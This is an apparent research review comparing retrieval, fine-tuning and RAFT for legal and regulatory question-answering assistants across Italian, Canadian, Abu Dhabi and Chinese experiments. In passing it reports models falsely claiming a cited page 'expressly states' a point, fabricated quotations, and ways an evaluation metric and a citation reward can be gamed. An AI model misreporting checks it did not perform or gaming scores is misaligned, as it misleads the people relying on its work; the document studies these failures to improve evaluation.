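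Other questions concerned policies too recent to be in the collection. The search returned older documents on related subjects, and the model answered confidently from them when it should have abstained. The same failure appears in experiments on Italian energy regulation. Mathur and colleagues report that in several of these cases, stronger retrieval made the wrong answers more confident.

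## Italian energy regulation: retrieval, fine-tuning and both together

Developers can combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model on question-answer pairs and then also giving it retrieved text. In the Ontario test, this combination scored about the same as retrieval alone, but 27 questions were too few to show whether the two differ. Pellegrini's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Studying RAG architectures and Fine-Tuned LLMs for The Energy Trading Regulations Domain* (2025–26), reports a larger test. Pellegrini built an assistant for staff of the Italian energy company Edison and tested five open models on 144 questions in four set-ups: the plain model, RAG, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with RAG.

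Pellegrini concludes that models get their facts from retrieval and their style from fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned models often answer from memory instead of using the retrieved text. If this last point is right, training on synthetic pairs can damage a RAG system. The thesis has some evidence for that point, but less than Pellegrini claims.

### Training pairs from the same documents as the test

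Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in the role of a senior legal expert at Edison, wrote 1,008 question-answer pairs from energy regulations. It was instructed to use formal language, cite articles and give examples from Edison's business. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each pair for style, structure and completeness, and Pellegrini dropped the 54 that scored below 6.06 out of 10. This filter did not check the answers against the regulations they came from. Of the remaining 954 pairs, 70% were used for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training, and 15% for testing.

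Pellegrini split the pairs at random, balancing only their quality scores, so the training and test questions came from the same pool of documents. The German experiment, by contrast, kept every tested section out of training. With Pellegrini's split, a fine-tuned model could have learned some of the tested law, so its scores may reflect knowledge as well as style. It probably didn't learn much law, because two pairs from one regulation can concern unrelated articles and training was short. With about 668 pairs in batches of 32 and at most three passes, the LoRA matrices were updated at most about 63 times.

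In an earlier attempt to teach style alone, Pellegrini trained a model on 13,000 question-answer pairs, mostly about general civil law and written by GPT-5.2, and its answers became incoherent. The thesis still describes fine-tuning as a way to teach only format and tone, which fits the abandoned training set better than the final one.

Pellegrini deliberately left some documents out of the search index, and half of the test questions (72 of 144) came from those documents. Under the RAG prompt, the model had to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise give a fixed refusal, so it should abstain on these questions. But a fine-tuned model had also trained on question-answer pairs from the missing documents.

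### Scores that mark down refusals

Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the answers. It compared each one with Gemini's reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 as a pass, but was not given the retrieved text. These are some of the average scores for the five models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, and Qwen 3 32B and 80B).

| Score | Plain model | RAG | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
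| Accuracy | 3.55 | 3.99 | 4.52 | 4.87 |
| Citation | 3.00 | 3.78 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 7.97 | 4.39 | 5.16 |
| Style | 4.30 | 4.76 | 6.07 | 6.09 |
| "Grounding" | 3.86 | 2.92 | 4.75 | 3.50 |
| Relevance | 4.72 | 3.97 | 5.64 | 5.66 |

"Grounding" here measures how well an answer applies the law to Edison's business, for instance with a plausible example, and not, as is usual, whether the answer follows the retrieved text. Robustness measures how consistent five answers to the same question are, so a model that refuses in the same words all five times gets a perfect score.

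Fine-tuning's apparent advantage over RAG in accuracy comes from the low marks the judge gave to refusals. The judge had no instructions about refusals, so it compared each one with Gemini's full answer. Pellegrini reports separate scores for the 72 questions whose source was in the index, and scores for the other 72 can be calculated from the overall averages. RAG's accuracy averaged 3.99 overall and 5.60 on the answerable questions, so its average on the unanswerable ones was 2 × 3.99 − 5.60 = 2.38.

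| Score | Plain model, answerable | RAG, answerable | Plain model, unanswerable | RAG, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.21 | 5.60 | 3.89 | 2.38 |
| Citation | 2.75 | 5.26 | 3.25 | 2.30 |
| Robustness | 5.20 | 7.85 | 5.06 | 8.09 |

When the index contained the source, RAG nearly doubled the citation score and raised accuracy by 2.4 points to 5.60, which is still below the pass mark. The thesis gives no separate figures for how the fine-tuned model did on these questions, but its overall accuracy was 4.52, about a point lower than RAG's.

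One question was what a 2024 EU regulation requires of "IIP platforms". The plain models produced made-up meanings for the acronym, such as "Integrated Investment Platforms", and linked it to the wrong legislation. With RAG, the models correctly identified these as Inside Information Platforms, which need authorisation from the EU energy regulator ACER.

On the unanswerable questions, RAG scored 1.5 points below the plain model. This was largely because RAG correctly refused to answer, as instructed, and the judge scored these refusals lower than the plain model's poor answers from memory.

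Fine-tuning's advantage over the plain model is partly due to answer length. Pellegrini capped answers at 1,024 tokens, a limit that the plain Qwen 32B reached in 526 of its 720 answers and the fine-tuned models never reached. Citations hardly improved with fine-tuning, from 3.00 to 3.23, although Gemini's instructions required every training answer to cite articles. Citations were also the fine-tuned model's weak point in Ontario.

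Pellegrini noticed the problem with refusals and had Gemma 27B's RAG answers judged again, with a prompt that gave correct refusals at least a 6. Accuracy rose from 3.97 to 5.72 and the overall score from 3.97 to 5.80. Under the old prompt, the fine-tuned Gemma had scored 4.83 overall without retrieval and 4.86 with it. The comparison is not fair, because Pellegrini did not re-judge the fine-tuned answers and the new prompt also contained more information about Edison's business. Something else must have changed too, because the part of the overall score that does not depend on the judge rose from 1.72 to 3.33. That part makes up a fifth of the score and comes from a program that counts how many of the reference answer's nouns and numbers reappear. Still, the ranking of RAG and fine-tuning clearly depends on how highly correct refusals are scored.

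### How often the models abstained

The thesis counts refusals for two models, both using RAG without fine-tuning. Each model answered each question five times, giving 360 answers in each half of the test.

| | Gemma 27B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the index, answered | 293 | 320 |
| Source in the index, refused | 67 | 40 |
| Source missing, answered | 77 | 228 |
| Source missing, refused | 283 | 132 |

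When the source was missing, Gemma still answered 21% of the time and Llama 63%. One question concerned "nominations matching" at interconnection points, which the retrieved text did not define. Llama combined the definition of a distribution system operator with fragments of a company policy and produced a made-up technical procedure. Its response to a question about replacing faulty gas meters apologised that the answer was missing, but then listed general gas market guidelines from memory.

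Llama also answered more of the questions whose source was in the index, but this is probably not a strength, because the search may have missed the right passage even when the document was there. One question asked when companies must publish inside information at weekends, and the search returned only general duties. Pellegrini found that such failures caused many of the refusals. All the models received the same passages, so if most of Gemma's 67 refusals were correct, Llama must have answered some of the same questions without the text it needed.

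Few real users would ask about missing documents in half of their questions. If one question in ten had no source and the rates stayed the same, about 3% of Gemma's answers and 7% of Llama's would be ones the model should have withheld.

Pellegrini attributes the difference to model size, which is plausible but hard to establish from two models by different companies. The robustness scores give some indirect evidence about the other models, because repeated refusals raise the score. With RAG, the three largest models scored between 8.88 and 9.19, Gemma 4B scored 7.14 and Llama 3B scored 5.48. Larger models seem to abstain more reliably, but the gap between the two small models suggests that the original training also matters.

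### Whether fine-tuned models ignored the text

Pellegrini gives three reasons to think that fine-tuned models ignored retrieved text: their "grounding" score fell when they had retrieval, they answered when they should have refused, and they were less robust than plain RAG.

The "grounding" score measures relevance to Edison, so it doesn't show how much the answers rely on the text. Even if it did, it would favor the combination (3.50) over plain RAG (2.92).

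The failure to abstain is more serious, but the thesis does not report how often the combination refused. Refusals would be easy to count because their wording is fixed. Answering when the governing text is missing is also different from ignoring it. Pellegrini offers the simpler explanation that the models learned always to answer because nearly all the training pairs matched a question with an answer. Adding some refusals to the training data might correct that without changing how the models use text.

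The fall in robustness, from 7.97 to 5.16, is better evidence. Fewer refusals would lower the score, but they can't explain the whole fall. If the combination had kept plain RAG's 7.85 on answerable questions, its score on the rest would have to be 2 × 5.16 − 7.85 = 2.47, far below the 4.39 that fine-tuned models averaged without retrieval. So the combination was almost certainly less consistent even when the source was in the index.

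The citation scores, which Pellegrini does not use in this argument, are more direct evidence. Plain RAG scored 2.30 for citation on unanswerable questions, mostly for refusals that cite nothing. If the combination scored at least that on unanswerable questions, it scored at most 2 × 3.54 − 2.30 = 4.78 on answerable ones, against 5.26 for plain RAG. If it instead matched the fine-tuned models' overall citation score (3.23) on unanswerable questions, the 4.78 falls to 3.85. The same calculation for accuracy gives 5.22, against 5.60 for plain RAG. The fine-tuned models probably did use the articles in their prompts less, mainly when citing them.

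It is less clear that memory was the cause. Plain RAG ran on Amazon's cloud service, while the fine-tuned models ran on a supercomputer with their weights compressed to four bits, which can make a model slightly worse. The training examples were also short and contained no retrieved text, whereas the RAG prompts held 15 to 20 passages, each with its surrounding text. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the models worse at handling long prompts. Running the models without fine-tuning on the supercomputer, with RAG and the same compression, would have shown how much the hardware and compression contributed.

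Researchers could directly test whether a model answers from a retrieved article by changing a deadline in the article from one day to three and checking which number the model gives. They have done this with general knowledge, but not with Italian energy law.

### How training can favour memory over text

Pellegrini attributes the result to context-parametric inversion, a term from Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024). In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, they fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters on general instructions and repeatedly tested whether the models' answers followed passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as one suggesting that the capital of France is Lyon. On questions about fictional world events, Llama 2 7B followed the passage about 40% of the time at first, rising to almost 90% early in training. It then followed the passage less and less, even as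 its scores on standard tests kept rising.

Learning facts that contradicted the test does not fully explain the decline. The decline continued when Goyal and colleagues removed training examples about countries and capitals, and when they kept only examples that came with a text. It almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of those examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the text.

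They illustrate the difference with two questions. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question is which instrument Emmy played, the model needs the passage. If the passage and the question are about Einstein, the model can answer from memory. In their simplified network, the score for each possible answer is roughly

score = a_text · v_text + a_name · v_name,

where v_text and v_name measure how strongly the passage and the name each suggest that answer, and the a's are the attention that the model pays to them. Training adjusts the a's, and each example pushes in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the right answer.

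Suppose, with invented numbers, the model starts with p = 0.05 for Emmy's violin and 0.6 for Einstein's. The pushes are 0.95 and 0.4, so the Emmy example dominates and attention moves to the text. Later, p might be 0.98 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein. The pushes are then 0.02 and 0.2, so the Einstein example dominates and attention moves back to the name, which alone is a good guide in that example.

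This explains only part of what happened in the Italian experiment, because the rise and fall depend on training examples that include a text, and Pellegrini's pairs had none. A second result from the simplified network is closer to the Italian case. Adding questions that come without a text, and whose answers the model already knows, strengthens the push towards the name at the start of training and leaves the push towards the text unchanged. But the models did not already know most of the answers about energy law, as the plain models' accuracy of 3.55 shows.

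A later experiment matches Pellegrini's training more closely. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same 29,000 examples, either with relevant text or without it. On tests that supplied relevant text, the models trained without it scored 5.5 points lower on average. On questions where the text contradicted common knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.7% after training without text and 72.3% after training with it. Adding a passage to the prompt also changed the model's internal states less after training without text.

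Lee and colleagues did not compare these models with untrained ones, so their results show that closed-book training is worse than open-book training for this purpose, but not that it does harm. The German experiment suggests that closed-book training need not do harm, since both models there got better at answering from a supplied passage. However, the passage would seldom have contradicted what the models had already learned.

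The format of the prompt may matter too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to find it. Most did worse after instruction tuning, the general training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They improved when the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B recovered 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. So the model could still use the text but was less likely to do so in the conversation format it had learned.

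When adding retrieval, Pellegrini kept the training prompt's description of the assistant to trigger the style learned in training. The description might also have triggered the habit of answering without a source, which Pellegrini could have easily tested by rewording the prompt.

### One-line claims and whole passages

More recent work suggests that how often a model repeats a text's claims depends heavily on how the text is written. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models before and after instruction tuning. Each model was given a false claim either in one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a short passage with supporting details, such as a place in the NBA. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model repeated the false claim.

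| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

After tuning, the models usually rejected the bare sentence but still nearly always accepted the passage. Earlier work cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly found that models followed fluent passages about 96% of the time, even when the passages contradicted the models' memory. Tuning doesn't always make models more likely to reject claims in the prompt. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with beliefs stated in the prompt more often than the untuned one.

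The format of the test may explain part of the contrast. In the one-sentence version, the model had to complete a repeated sentence, while the passage ended with a question. The facts were also famous, and each answer was one word long.

A retrieved section of a statute is more like the passage, because it usually has several connected sentences in official language and often a heading. An ordinary instruction-tuned model should therefore tend to follow it, even if the model learned an older wording in training. This makes general instruction tuning alone less likely to cause a model to ignore the law in its prompt.

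Some legal texts are closer to the single sentence. An amending act might say only that "48 hours" replaces "24 hours" in section 27(1), and a small chunk might contain one subsection with no heading. Pandere and colleagues warn that tuned models may discount true updates this terse. A model's memory is also most likely to be out of date on amended law. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' answers were hardest to change on facts that vary over time or are in dispute. It therefore seems safer to index the full amended section, with its heading and date, than the amending act.

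Pandere and colleagues studied general instruction tuning, not further training on one body of law. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of pairs with the old deadline might still give that deadline even when shown the complete new section. Pellegrini's experiment can't show whether it would, because it included no questions about rules that changed between training and retrieval.

### Possible remedies

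Pellegrini proposes a filter to stop the model from answering without a source. If no retrieved passage is similar enough to the question, the program returns the refusal without calling the model. Pellegrini expects this to eliminate hallucinations on questions with no source, but did not test it. The filter should work for a question about divorce, but much less well for one about an energy regulation missing from the collection, because the other energy regulations will look similar. For the weekend question, the system retrieved passages on the right subject that did not contain the answer. A similarity threshold high enough to exclude them would also block questions the system could answer.

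Adding refusals to the training pairs addresses the model's tendency to answer every question. A related problem is that the model neglects the text it is given, and Goyal and colleagues tried three remedies for this. Removing the examples that the model could answer from memory worked best, but it requires training data that includes texts. Training only the parts of the network that direct attention helped on one of their three tests and lowered general performance. This second remedy would be easy to try by limiting LoRA to those parts, whereas Pellegrini applied it to all the main layers.

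They also added training examples with altered facts, as *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) does. For a statute, this could mean changing "24 hours" to "48 hours" in the supplied section and training the model to answer "48 hours". The method suits law because real amendments make the same kind of change. But in the tests by Goyal and colleagues it helped only with conflicts similar to the added examples, and in one experiment accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 76% to 62%. The model may also remember the invented law, though Lee and colleagues found that models memorised altered facts less strongly when the training prompt contained the altered text.

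Wang and colleagues mark the training examples that depend on a text with a special token, then add the same token whenever a user supplies a text. A RAG system could add the token automatically whenever it adds passages. Lee and colleagues keep two models, one trained with texts and one without, and use the first only when the prompt includes a text. This worked better than training one model on a mixture, though an assistant that always retrieves would need only the model trained with texts.

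Training with the text in the prompt is the most direct remedy, but it can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), this kind of training made the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna more faithful to supplied texts but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. A legal assistant trained this way might be less reliable at following an instruction to abstain when the text is missing.

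## Canadian acts and financial rules: fine-tuning a model to read the text it is given

In open-book fine-tuning, each training prompt contains the statute, so the model learns to find, apply and quote the words that decide a question instead of memorizing the law. *GRACE*, a dataset made for this purpose, has 1,915 questions with reasoning and answers, drawn from 272 Canadian federal acts and regulations. Its developers used it to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and called the result CLeAR-4B.

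When the act was in the prompt, the trained model quoted it six times as often as the untrained model did. About a fifth of the trained model's quotations were not in the act, almost the same share as before training.

### Three models and a string check

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote the questions, the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra answered them, and GLM-5.2 judged a sample of the answers. The three models come from different companies, and none judged its own work, unlike GPT-4 in the German project.

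Gemini received one act at a time, or one part if the act was too long, and wrote three kinds of question. Of these, 914 require an argument for an assigned side. Another 667 give complete facts and ask for the outcome. The remaining 334 leave out a fact that decides the outcome under the act, without hinting that anything is missing. Nemotron received no label for the kind of question, so it had to detect the missing fact on its own.

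One question concerns the federal act that bars non-Canadians from buying residential property. A foreign embassy in Ottawa has bought a home for visiting diplomatic staff, and a citizens' group argues that the ban in section 4(1) applies. The model must defend the purchase. Nemotron's answer relies on section 4(4), under which the ban does not hinder a foreign state from buying property for diplomatic or consular purposes. The dispute is one-sided because section 4(4) defeats the group's argument, but it is useful for training because the model has to read past the prohibition to the exception and copy its words.

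A simple program then compared every quotation with the act and put it in one of six tiers.

| Tier | What the program found |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same characters appear in the act |
| Normalised | The text matches after differences in spacing and emphasis are removed |
| Cleaned | It matches after quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation are removed too |
| Assembled | The quotation joins separate pieces, and every piece is in the act |
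| Partial | At least half of the pieces are in the act |
| Unsupported | None of the above |

The team discarded any question with a partial or unsupported quotation. It accepted assembled quotations because Nemotron often joined a provision's opening words to the one subparagraph that applied. Lawyers also quote this way, and sometimes have to, as with the item on temples in Brazil's Article 150.

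But joining pieces can also reverse the law's meaning. From section 4 of the housing act, a model could assemble "it is prohibited for … a foreign state … to purchase, directly or indirectly, any residential property". Every piece is in the act, but the result contradicts section 4(4) in the case of an embassy. The published rules set no minimum length for a piece and do not require the pieces to come from one provision.

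Even an exact match proves only that the words appear somewhere in the act. An answer that accurately quoted only section 4(1) would pass the check but wrongly tell the embassy that its purchase was illegal. The check would also pass a real quotation attributed to the wrong section. The team relied on GLM-5.2 to find such errors, and made it work through the statute before reading each answer's conclusion. But GLM-5.2 judged only a sample, and the unjudged examples stayed in the dataset. A Canadian legal expert agreed to review some examples but did not finish before the paper was due, so nobody knows how many legal errors remain.

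For the narrower job of checking quotations, a program is still better than a model. Liu and colleagues planted misquotations in legal briefs by swapping one or two words for synonyms. GPT-5 found 95.2% of them but needed about 15 steps per excerpt, and weaker models found only around half. A string comparison would find all of them almost instantly if it had the text of the decision.

Models can also report a check that they did not carry out properly. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice citations to the wrong page of a court decision. For about two thirds of the errors they missed, the models claimed that the page "expressly states" the point or directly supports it. When GPT-5 missed one of the harder errors in a passage with a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. In those cases, searching the page for the quotation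 would have exposed the mistake.

### More quotations, but the same share of false ones

The Canadian team tested both models on 195 questions from acts it had kept out of training. In the table, section recall is the share of the sections Nemotron cited that the model also cited. Section precision is the share of the sections the model cited that Nemotron also cited. Word overlap (ROUGE-1) measures how closely the model's wording resembles Nemotron's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

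| Model and prompt | Quotations | Unsupported | Section recall | Section precision | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with the act | 57 | 21.1% | 57.9% | 88.9% | 0.20 |
| CLeAR-4B, with the act | 344 | 19.5% | 78.1% | 85.1% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, without the act | 184 | 96.7% | 9.8% | 74.3% | 0.17 |
| CLeAR-4B, without the act | 273 | 83.2% | 16.5% | 44.6% | 0.52 |

With the act supplied, training raised the number of genuine quotations from 45 to 276 and the number of unsupported ones from 12 to 67. The share of unsupported quotations barely changed, but the base model produced only 57 quotations, too few to rule out a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction. CLeAR-4B averaged about one unsupported quotation per three answers, compared with one per 16 for the base model.

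This is a little surprising, because the training examples contained no quotations that had failed the check. CLeAR-4B learned to quote as often as its teacher but not to copy as accurately. Some of the failures may be trivial, since a long quotation with one wrong word counts as unsupported, just like an invented one, and the paper does not separate the two. But one wrong word can change what a statute requires, for example if "may" replaces "must".

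The 67 false quotations are also easy to remove before anyone reads them, because the act is in the prompt and a program can run the same comparison on every answer. The reader would then get six times as many genuine quotations as the base model supplies. By that measure, the training was worthwhile even though it did not make quotation more reliable.

The rise in section recall suggests that CLeAR-4B also became better at finding the relevant provisions. But the model was trained on Nemotron's answers and scored against them, so it may only have learned which sections Nemotron tends to mention, such as definitions. The test also supplied the text, so it doesn't measure how well CLeAR-4B would answer from poor search results.

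### Fluent quotation from memory

Without the act, the base model often gave incomplete or malformed replies, so readers could at least see that something was wrong. CLeAR-4B still wrote fluent legal prose with 1.4 quotations per answer, but about 227 of its 273 quotations were not in the act. Its wording was still far closer to Nemotron's than the base model's was when the base model had the act. A reader who judged these two sets of answers by how much they sounded like good legal answers would have chosen CLeAR-4B's, which were written without the act.

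CLeAR-4B's quotations were genuine 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the base model. Some of this difference might come from the questions. The embassy scenario mentions section 4(1) and describes the ban, so a model could cite the right section and repeat a phrase or two without knowing the act. When CLeAR-4B named a section, it was wrong more often than the base model, at least by Nemotron's standard.

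False quotations are particularly dangerous because readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer copied the words from the source. A reader who would check a paraphrase may not check a quotation. Liu and colleagues found an example in a motion filed in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*. The motion attributed a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain the sentence.

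If a legal assistant's search returns no statute, the program should refuse to call a model like CLeAR-4B. A search that returns the wrong act is harder to guard against, and the Canadian experiment did not test this. The 334 questions with missing facts are poor preparation for it, since they included the act but left the client's story incomplete. Nemotron also labelled each question as sufficient or insufficient, but the team did not train CLeAR-4B to produce these labels.

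### What RAFT teaches when the right passage is missing

RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) prepares a model for imperfect search by adding irrelevant passages, called distractors, to the training prompts. A share *P* of the prompts also contains the right passage, and the rest contain only distractors. Published accounts disagree about what the model should learn from the prompts without the right passage.

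In the original method, which Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAFT*, the target answer stays the same. For a question *q* with answer *A*, the average loss is

L = − P · log p(A | q, right passage, distractors) − (1 − P) · log p(A | q, distractors).

The second term is closed-book fine-tuning with irrelevant text in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues write that removing the passage means "compelling the model to memorize answers". In the Ontario example, the prompt might contain sections 25, 26 and 44, and the target would still be "24 hours' written notice, under section 27(1)". RAFT's target answers also quote the right passage word for word, so when the passage is missing, the model practises quoting a section that isn't in the prompt, a task CLeAR-4B did badly.

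In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) write that RAFT teaches a model to abstain from inventing evidence by withholding the passage. This roughly describes their own version of RAFT, but not the original. Their teacher model, GPT-4o-mini, had to use only the supplied documents and say so when these did not settle the question. If the prompt contained sections 25, 26 and 44, the target answer would state that they do not give the notice period. Because the two versions teach opposite habits under the same name, a developer who wants an assistant that abstains has to check the training answers.

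Some evidence suggests that the original version does make models memorise material. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025) applied it to questions about chip-design software. Without the relevant document, the trained model reproduced more of the correct answers than the untrained one, which the paper attributes to memorisation.

Training a model to abstain can also lower its accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that other researchers had trained to answer only from retrieved documents. Both abstained correctly more often but attempted fewer of the questions they could have answered, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the other. The benchmark accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which these models were trained not to use, so the loss would probably matter less in a legal assistant. Still, such training would probably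 prevent some good answers as well as bad ones.

### How well RAFT works

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on medical questions (PubMedQA), questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), and requests for code that uses three software collections. The scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
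| RAG without training | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning and RAG | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Giving retrieved documents to the closed-book model lowered its score on four of the five tests, and on TensorFlow Hub by 26 points. This supports Pellegrini's suspicion that training without texts can make a model worse at using them. RAFT avoided the loss. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, however, it scored no better than the closed-book model with no documents at all, so being able to read them added nothing there. (The very low scores for the untrained model mostly reflect answers in the wrong form.)

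The benefit of removing the right passage is less clear. The best value of *P* was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. The test prompts in that comparison always contained the right passage, so the results do not show what the model does when a search fails. The test questions also all came from the same documents as the training, where memorised answers help most. Because statutes change, it seems safer either to keep the passage in every training prompt or to train the model to abstain when the passage is missing.

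Adding distractors (irrelevant passages) to the training data has better support. Models trained with only the right passage did worse than those that had also seen irrelevant ones. The Ontario results may also support this. Asaria and colleagues describe their combined model as trained to select the correct citation from retrieved candidates, and it beat RAG alone with ten chunks but not with five. This could be because training mainly helps with long lists, but each gap is only about three questions.

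### Financial rules in Abu Dhabi

Deußer and colleagues tested their version of RAFT on financial regulation. They wanted models small enough for a bank to run on its own hardware, since compliance questions are often confidential. Their questions came from ObliQA, a dataset introduced in *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 generated the dataset's 27,869 questions from 40 rulebooks and similar documents of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. Experts there reviewed 991 questions and judged 87% of the attached passages relevant.

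The published training and test questions share source documents, so Deußer and colleagues split them again by document. They also trained a search model on the rules and combined it with BM25. The combination found 77.4% of the relevant passages in its top ten, compared with 67.8% for BM25 alone and 25.6% for the search model before training.

For fine-tuning they used only 150 to 200 examples. In 70% of these, the prompt held the right passage and three distractors from their own search, and in the rest it held four distractors. They scored the answers with RePASs, a measure from *RIRAG* that compares an answer with the retrieved passages and needs no reference answer:

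RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3.

E is the probability that some sentence in the passages supports a given sentence of the answer, averaged over the answer's sentences. C is the same average for contradiction. O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. Small language models estimate all three. The table gives the scores on 150 questions for the three models that the team managed to fine-tune.

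| Model | No training | Worked examples in the prompt | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.666 |

RAFT raised all three scores, but Qwen did just as well with three worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The highest score in the study, 0.735, came from a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 but had not been fine-tuned with RAFT. Fine-tuning that model failed for technical reasons. The gains were also specific to these rules. On Australian court decisions, without further training, two of the three fine-tuned models scored lower than the versions that had not been fine-tuned.

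A control experiment casts more doubt on the scores. Untrained Qwen, given no passages, still scored 0.657, only 0.011 below its score with retrieval. Deußer and colleagues found that its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. They were also vague, and vague answers contradict little, so C fell from 0.189 to 0.081. That made up for most of the drop in O from 0.301 to 0.169.

In *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) had already shown that RePASs is easy to game. They pasted together the obligations from the retrieved passages without trying to answer the question, and scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for human experts.

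RePASs is especially unsuitable for testing abstention. A refusal that supports, contradicts and covers nothing has E = C = O = 0 and scores one third, about half as much as a fluent answer from memory. Deußer and colleagues don't count refusals separately, so their experiment does not show whether withholding the passage taught the models to abstain. Training on a few hundred examples did make the answers more complete. Qwen's coverage of obligations rose from 0.301 to 0.409, and its contradictions fell slightly. The team calls this a gain in RePASs, not proof of better grounding, which seems right.

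### Training the search itself

All these models take the search results as given. In *Legal-R1*, Pang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide what to search for in Chinese law and when to stop. In their example, which they describe as idealised, a user asks whether someone who missed a court's 25-day deadline to repay a loan will automatically go on the public blacklist of people who defy judgments. The model looks up the rule and finds that it depends on ability to pay. It then searches for how courts determine that, for exemptions, and for a similar case, and answers no. A single search with the user's words might have returned only the first rule. Repeated searching could also help find exclusions that are far from the rule they limit, like the one for shared kitchens in Ontario, if the model searches for whom the act covers.

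The system uses three copies of Qwen3-8B. One plans the searches, one ranks and condenses the results, and one writes the answer. Pang and colleagues trained only the planner. It first imitated search records from a stronger model, with the loss

L = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 0 for tokens of retrieved text and 1 for all others. The model therefore gets no credit for predicting the wording of a statute, whereas the original RAFT trains it to reproduce a passage it was not given. Some law can still get into the weights, because the reasoning and answers in the records count towards the loss and may repeat the retrieved wording.

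Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that had four main parts: the correctness of the answer (weight 1.00), whether the retrieved evidence supported it (0.32), the quality of the queries (0.20) and similarity to the recorded search (0.08). Smaller terms rewarded the correct format and penalised long or repetitive searches. If each main part is scored from 0 to 1, a correct answer from memory with useless evidence scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.60, so the reward only partly encourages finding the law.

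It also has no term for whether a cited provision is real. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes such a term, which is the share of statute citations in the model's reasoning that match an actual provision. That should discourage fabricated citations, though it would do little about misgrounded ones. A model could also raise its share by omitting citations that might not match a real provision.

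Pang and colleagues tested the system on *LexEval* and on LawBench, another set of Chinese legal tasks. The first two columns below give the benchmarks' own scores, and the average also includes grades from an LLM judge.

| System | LawBench | *LexEval* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 24.7 | 18.0 | 27.9 |
| Trained planner, no search | 26.2 | 55.5 | 45.9 |
| R-Search, an earlier search-trained model | 43.0 | 45.1 | 45.6 |
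| Untrained Qwen3-8B, with search | 52.0 | 50.5 | 55.9 |
| Legal-R1 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no search | 54.8 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no search | 62.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

Legal-R1 beat R-Search by 14.7 points and the untrained model with search, a fairer comparison, by 4.4 points. Legal-R1 used about twice as many tokens on LawBench. Nearly all the benefit of training came from imitation, since reinforcement learning raised the average only from 59.98 to 60.28. In a separate test of 769 questions, the system's search found the right provision 80.9% of the time, against 77.9% for BM25.

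On *LexEval*, the trained planner scored 55.5 without search, within about a point of the full system. Training had raised this closed-book score by 37 points, even though the loss excluded the retrieved text. Much of the gain probably came from familiarity with the tasks, because the training questions covered many of the same types. The team did remove source texts that overlapped with the benchmarks.

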